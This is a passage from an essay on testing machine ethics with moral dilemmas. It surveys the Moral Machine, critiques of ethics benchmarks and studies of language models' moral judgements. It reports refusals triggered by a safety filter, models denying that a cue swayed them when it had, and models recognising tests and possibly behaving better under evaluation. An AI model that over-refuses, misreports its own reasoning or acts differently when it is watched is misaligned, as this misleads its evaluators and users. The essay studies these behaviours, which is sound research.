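Both companies also set limits that no user can lift, such as bans on helping to build weapons of mass destruction and on producing sexual material involving children. Anthropic accepts that following such a limit may occasionally be wrong, but it thinks reliability matters more. This is the same argument for strict rules as in the railway example, and it is strong here because a persuasive case for helping to build a bioweapon is much more likely to be a trick than a true exception.

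Anthropic's limits restrict what Claude itself does. Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but it has no absolute duty to prevent one, so it can always satisfy every limit at once by refusing. Refusing would not always satisfy Asimov's first law, because that law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm.

An AI system can give a balanced answer when a user asks for its opinion about abortion, but balance isn't possible when an agent finds what look like preparations for an attack in a user's mail. In the second case, both companies favour restraint. OpenAI did not want its models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, and Anthropic wanted Claude, for the time being, to "basically rule out" unauthorised whistleblowing. These rules protect many innocent users from false reports, but they also mean that a possible victim may get no warning unless the user or the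 company gives one.

### Whether moral deliberation can be computed

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin argues that genuine dilemmas show computers cannot be a model of practical reason. He says a digital computer is a Turing machine, which delivers unambiguous results, while in a genuine dilemma both obligations persist whatever the agent decides. A utilitarian who finds two options equally good can roll dice, but Nida-Rümelin thinks a genuine dilemma is too serious for that, and that the choice reveals a person's fundamental attitude.

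An unambiguous result can still describe an unresolved conflict. A program can report that two requirements hold and neither overrides the other, as in conflict-tolerant logics, or it can leave the two options unranked. If it must act, it can draw lots. Nida-Rümelin may be right that a lottery is a shameful way to choose between Sophie's children, though Taurek thought that tossing a coin could express equal concern for everyone. This objection to lotteries doesn't show that a machine can't do what a better decider would do.

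The technical meaning of "non-computable" does not support his argument either. A problem is non-computable when it has infinitely many cases and every possible program fails on at least one of them. A program can handle any finite list of cases by storing the answers. If a genuine dilemma has no single right answer, a program that doesn't produce one hasn't failed in this sense.

Computing power is a more practical limit. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) examines how the available resources both enable and constrain ethical decisions. A machine that tried to predict every effect of every possible act would run out of time, especially if other agents were reacting to it. People have the same problem and manage with rules of thumb. Nida-Rümelin's stronger point is that Sartre's student expresses a commitment to a way of life by staying or going, which a program does not do by drawing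 lots.

### The harms that remain

Whichever of these methods a system uses, someone with a claim to live dies in Switch, because no way of combining principles creates an option that saves everyone.

The people affected by a system's decision will usually have had no part in setting the credences, counting the votes or correcting the robot. A carmaker, for example, cannot ask every pedestrian its cars will meet what they want, although a care system can ask the woman it serves.

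Some of the harm after a decision is easier to reduce. Even if turning the trolley was permissible, the railway may owe the dead man's family compensation and an honest account of why the software did it. A record of the software's reasons would give the family something to challenge, which a bare score of +1.2 would not. The railway could set aside money for compensation before the first trolley runs.

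## What dilemmas can and cannot test in a machine

A railway company will want to test software that weighs moral principles before letting it control a switch. Engineers normally test software by comparing what it does with what it ought to do. That works for software that controls brakes, but people who know all the facts of Switch still disagree about what ought to be done, and in a genuine dilemma the software would do wrong whatever it did.

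Dilemmas can still expose faults. Software that turns the trolley only when that option is listed first is faulty, whichever answer to Switch is correct. A test can measure a system's verdict, whether the verdict stays the same when the case is reworded, the quality of the system's reasons, or how it acts when the choice is real. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of the moral competence of language models, published between 2020 and 2025. Many of the studies measured more than one thing.

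| What the test measures | What counts as passing | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Matching a reference answer, such as a survey majority | 52 (75%) |
| Verdict | Staying within the range of reasonable answers | 10 (15%) |
| Consistency | Answering similar or repeated questions alike | 28 (41%) |
| Reasons | Supporting the verdict with good reasoning | 27 (39%) |
| Conduct | Acting well in an interactive simulation | 2 (3%) |

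Snoswell and colleagues think researchers rely too much on reference answers. They would hold machines to the same standards that people in a diverse society hold one another to. A machine's verdicts should be reasonable, it should be able to justify them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. By these standards, a program that turns the trolley in Switch and one that doesn't could both pass, while a robot surgeon that killed the young man in Transplant would fail.

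Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a consequentialist who approves of the operation in Transplant will object if that answer is judged unreasonable. The standard also fits Sophie's choice badly, because believers in genuine dilemmas think every option open to her is wrong. A test could at least fault a system that told her the choice was easy.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of reference answers comes from the Moral Machine, the website that also produced the 42-country figures for Switch and Footbridge. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose between two outcomes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) lists the comparisons. Some were between humans and pets, passengers and pedestrians, larger and smaller groups, or people crossing legally and jaywalkers. Others varied the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status,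 or whether the car had to swerve.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the main results in 2018, using nearly 40 million data points from around the world. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

Awad has said that the study's original purpose was only to describe people's preferences. But he and two of his co-authors also helped propose a voting system that would automate ethical decisions by combining people's opinions. A car that followed the majority of the website's visitors would spare a child before a pensioner. It could match their preferences perfectly and still break German law, which forbids driverless cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

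### Whether a dilemma can be a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a set of test items with a method of scoring. A program that scores 85% on a benchmark of labelled photographs has labelled 85% of them correctly. A car's score against the Moral Machine data measures only how often it agrees with the people who visited the website. LaCroix argues that it is a category mistake to treat such a score as a measure of how ethical the car is.

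Philosophers invented these cases for a different purpose. Foot was writing about abortion, and she used trams because people have fewer fixed opinions about them. She compared the tram driver with the judge to find out which difference between them changes our judgement. According to LaCroix, such a comparison shows only that if your intuitions about the two cases differ in this way, then a certain principle explains why.

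LaCroix also writes that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, which is too strong for most of the cases philosophers discuss. Foot expected nobody to hesitate about the tram driver, and many philosophers reject a theory if it permits the surgeon to operate in Transplant. But the objection to the Moral Machine doesn't depend on this claim, because even if Switch has a right answer, counting votes doesn't establish what it is.

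LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Such a benchmark would need moral facts to compare a machine's answers with, and philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Even if they do, no list of test cases can cover all the rare and dangerous situations a machine may meet. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values, because people then have to say whose values they mean.

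Their first argument is a good reason not to call a car "ethical" on the basis of its score, but a weaker reason not to test it. A German inspector can check whether the car ignores pedestrians' ages without knowing whether moral facts exist. The second argument also applies to crash tests, which are useful even though they don't cover every crash.

LaCroix gives an example of a fault that a dilemma about whom to save would not have revealed. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. The software had apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object.

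Two years before LaCroix's paper, Nallur had argued that engineers need some objective way to check their work and will go on using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative. This explains the practice but doesn't justify it, because a bad measure is still bad when there is no good one. The argument is stronger when the aim is to compare systems. If one care robot would tell Mr Smith the lie about the junkyard and another would not, a family choosing between them learns something useful, even if the test cannot show which robot is better.

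### Starting from cases that experts agree on

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who helped build the medical program that advised nurses about a patient refusing an antibiotic, avoid part of LaCroix's objection. Their approach, which they explain in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), starts with cases in which applied ethicists agree on both the morally relevant features and the right decision. The machine learns a general principle from these cases, and anyone who questions one of its actions can examine the cases behind the relevant part of the principle. Where the ethics is unsettled, the Andersons would keep humans involved in the decisions.

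This gives a tester reference answers and makes clear whose answers they are. But the agreed cases are not genuine dilemmas, because in each one requirement overrides the other, as in the case of the borrowed weapons. Passing the test therefore shows only that a machine can handle clear cases.

A machine that gives the common answers may still have learned the wrong principle. Most people agree on four cases: the tram driver, the framed man, Footbridge and Transplant. The distinction between killing and letting die, the doctrine of double effect, Thomson's idea of redirecting a threat and Kamm's principle all lead to the common answer in each case. A machine trained on those cases could have learned any of these principles, but they lead to conflicting answers in Switch and Loop.

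The Andersons also want the machine to resolve every contradiction as it learns. Erica Neely, another contributor to the paper, doubts that this is always possible, because every ethical theory has limits. In a genuine dilemma, a machine that removed the conflict would be overlooking one of its requirements.

### When a refusal looks like a principle

Most recent tests put dilemmas to language models. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-mini is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers asked whether models become more utilitarian as their reasoning improves.

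In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and two others, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The original question began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and limited the answer to yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich then changed the wording and collected 100 answers from each model for each version. One version described the case in full, and another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing the one person.

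| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 |

Of GPT-4o's 100 answers, 14 were yes, 17 were no, and 69 were refusals or unclear, so the 14% doesn't show a principled objection to killing. A researcher who dropped the 69 would report that GPT-4o pulls the lever 45% of the time, one who counted them as objections would report 14%, and one who described the case in full would report 100%. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice triggered a safety response unrelated to the morality of trolley cases.

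On Switch, reasoning made the answers more consistent but no more utilitarian. On Footbridge, the original wording had hidden a real difference between the models. When the question described the case, the two reasoning models often favoured pushing the man, while the other two never did.

Even a unanimous result may mean little. GPT-4o-mini always favoured pulling the lever in three of the versions, but it also said yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the original question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the drop.

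A person can consistently believe that pulling the lever is permissible without believing that anyone ought to pull it, so Himmelreich is not quite right to treat the different wordings as ways of asking the same thing. GPT-4o-mini answered that pushing the man off the footbridge was permissible 92% of the time, but almost never answered that the user should push him. This difference may be an accident in a model that answers yes to everything, but it could be a defensible view in a better one. A fair test should therefore not mark every difference between "may" and "should" as an inconsistency.

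### How easily an answer changes

Earlier models were also sensitive to wording. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell her sister-in-law that her brother is having an affair. The most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the same action under all four wordings in 82.7% of cases.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the stated consequences to count against a model's first choice. GPT-4o changed its choice in only 5.6% of cases, and they took this as a sign that larger models lean towards deontology. But a model can also keep its answer because it ignores the new information, or because the new consequences are too small to outweigh the reasons for its first choice.

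*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five later models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each answered 100 scenarios three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode. Thinking changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models also labelled each answer with the ethical theory behind it. This label changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than the verdict in every model, so it is a poor guide to what produced the answer.

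The models agreed with one another on 79 of the 100 scenarios in instant mode. On the other 21, which include many that philosophers also dispute, their agreement was close to chance. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on these 21 scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of that increase could be luck, because Madur chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. The amount of thinking also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens (pieces of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

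Madur found that the models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, so newer models may be more consistent than GPT-4o was. But ten pairs are too few to tell, and they did not include the kind of pressure real users apply.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested that pressure on DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. The models chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers then added a short cue favouring one group, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" the young, and compared the results with those for the same cue favouring the other. The cues changed how often the models chose a group by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the question changed it by about one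 point.

Some cues backfired. DeepSeek at first usually saved the six old people, but when the cue favoured the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Across the models, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects were backfires. When asked about a sample of them, from this task and another, the models recognised the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78% of cases. Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and users' preferences, but strengthened the effect of examples in which someone else had always favoured one group.

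These choices about whom to rescue show that a model that looks impartial in a plain test may be much easier to push in one direction than in the other. Because they concern rescue, they resemble Taurek's case of the scarce drug more than Switch, and they do not show how easily a user could talk a model into killing.

Jin and colleagues (2025) translated dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine into more than 100 languages and put them to 19 models. They found that how closely a model's preferences matched people's varied considerably by language. A railway that tested its software only in English would therefore not know how the software treats a passenger who asks for help in Swahili.

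### Grading the reasons

If two opposite answers can both be reasonable, a test could grade the reasoning and ignore the answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios in which either a person wants advice or an AI system has to act. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each scenario. Each criterion is weighted, from +3 for a point that a good response must include to −3 for a serious fault.

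In a scenario about AI chess tutors, for example, one grading criterion was whether the response mentioned that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini made this connection and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it. The grader is another language model, whose decisions the researchers first checked against those of human experts.

The researchers applied the criteria to the models' *thinking traces*, the working a reasoning model writes before its answer, or a summary of it where the company hides the original. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each of four models satisfied, and the average for all 14 models.

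| Model | Identifying what matters | Clear reasoning | Weighing considerations | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

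The models were good at avoiding harmful advice but much worse at explaining how competing considerations bear on each other, which is the skill a dilemma requires. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

The best feature of this method is its neutrality between opposing conclusions. For 30 of the scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for each of two opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Weak arguments scored significantly lower than strong ones.

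The scores favour longer traces, because they have more chances to mention something on the list. In several model families, a smaller model that wrote more outscored the largest one. The researchers therefore also report scores adjusted for length.

A more serious problem is that a model can list all the right considerations even if none of them affected its choice. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies and found none that checked whether a model's justification had led to its verdict. The denials that Blandfort and colleagues recorded suggest that researchers can't settle this by asking the model. Researchers could instead remove a consideration from the case and see whether the verdict changes. If a model's stated reason for sparing the man on the side track is that he had not consented, it should be more likely to turn the trolley once he has.

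Written scenarios also select the morally relevant facts in advance. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all tests give the model a story in which every sentence matters morally. But an AI agent sorting a user's mail gets hundreds of messages about invoices and lunch, and has to notice the one that looks like preparation for an attack. They found only one study that made a model pick out moral considerations from unfiltered information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

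### Choices with real consequences

People's answers to a hypothetical dilemma may not predict what they would do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) showed participants two cages of mice and told them that five mice were about to receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock. Participants could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. Of those who faced the choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about it said they would. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas like Footbridge did not predict who pressed the button.

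The experiment shows that people's real choices can differ greatly from their hypothetical ones, even when the choices are otherwise the same. But shocking a mouse is much less serious than causing a person's death, so the experiment does not show how people would behave at a railway switch.

The gap between answers and actions may have different causes in machines. People may misjudge how they would feel, whereas a language model answering a question has a different task, instructions and tools from one operating a switch. The gap can be just as large, as in the ConflictBench simulations, where models put people first less often than they had in single questions. Testers should therefore treat a model's written answer about Switch as a prediction and check it against what the model does in a simulation.

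### Models that recognise a test

A simulation helps only if the model behaves as it would outside one. Language models sometimes recognise that a task is a test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary work. This also matters for methods that grade thinking traces, because a trace is weaker evidence if the model writes it to suit a grader.

Trolley cases are especially easy for models to recognise because they are common in the textbooks and websites that models learn from. The question that Himmelreich repeated also mentions the trolley problem by name. A model may just be recalling what people usually say about a famous case. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of questions, which later models may have seen in training.

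A model that recognises a test could still behave as it would in ordinary use, but a tester who sees only the test can't tell whether it has. One check is to hide the same conflict in ordinary work. For example, the tester could have the model schedule repairs for a hospital and let it discover that keeping one patient's ventilator running means cutting the power to five others. If the model treats this case differently from Switch, either it has seen a moral difference between them or the familiar trolley story was affecting its answer.

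### What a fair test would include

A fair test of how a machine handles sacrifice would begin with cases that have an agreed answer, such as Transplant, and set a pass mark for them. For disputed cases such as Switch, it would report how often the system turned the trolley, left it alone, refused to answer or asked for more information, without combining these results into one score.

It would also change some details of the case that should affect the answer and some that should not. The table gives examples for Switch.

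| Change to the case | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| The options appear in reverse order | No |
| An onlooker says that one outcome would make him happy | No |
| The man on the side track agrees by radio to die | It may, because he has given up his claim not to be killed |
| An empty maintenance robot stands there instead of the man | Yes, if leaving the trolley alone was the answer before |
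| The man would die within minutes anyway | Disputed: Foot thought this mattered, and the German court did not |
| The question asks what is permissible, not what is required | It may |

A system that never changes its answer would do well on the first two rows but could fail the fourth, because consistency is good only when the differences between cases don't matter.

A two-option question hides as much about a system's judgement as about a survey participant's, so the test needs follow-up questions. For example, a tester could ask what the railway now owes the dead man's family. A system that answered "nothing, because five people lived" would have missed the moral residue.

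A test of self-sacrifice needs separate cases for a machine that sacrifices itself, one that sacrifices its passenger, and one that advises a person to accept a loss. A model's readiness to shut down its own servers doesn't show whether it would press a user to donate a kidney. Cases where the machine sacrifices itself should state who depends on it and whether it has a backup.

Nallur describes a self-sacrifice dilemma written for machines, the Burning Room, in which a robot has to decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object that matters to a human. The decision would be easy if the robot knew how much the human valued the object compared with the robot, but it has no time to find out. Suppose the robot is worth 2,000 euros to its owner, and a box in the fire is equally likely to contain family photographs worth 10,000 euros to her or old newspapers worth nothing. Saving the box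 is worth 5,000 euros on average, so the robot should go in.

This is a hidden-answer case because the missing answer is a fact about the owner. A tester can judge whether the robot's decision was right given what it knew, and check whether it had asked her about the box before the fire. If a stranger is in the room instead of a box, how much the owner values the robot no longer determines what it should do. A fair test would include both versions to see whether the machine can distinguish a question about its owner's preferences from one about somebody's life.

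The tester should then put the same conflicts into a simulation where the system has tools, time to act and the chance to look for a third option, and compare its conduct with its earlier answers. Each case needs many runs, on different days and in the languages that users speak. Himmelreich notes that a hundred answers per wording cost very little, so expense is not a good reason to ask a written question only once.
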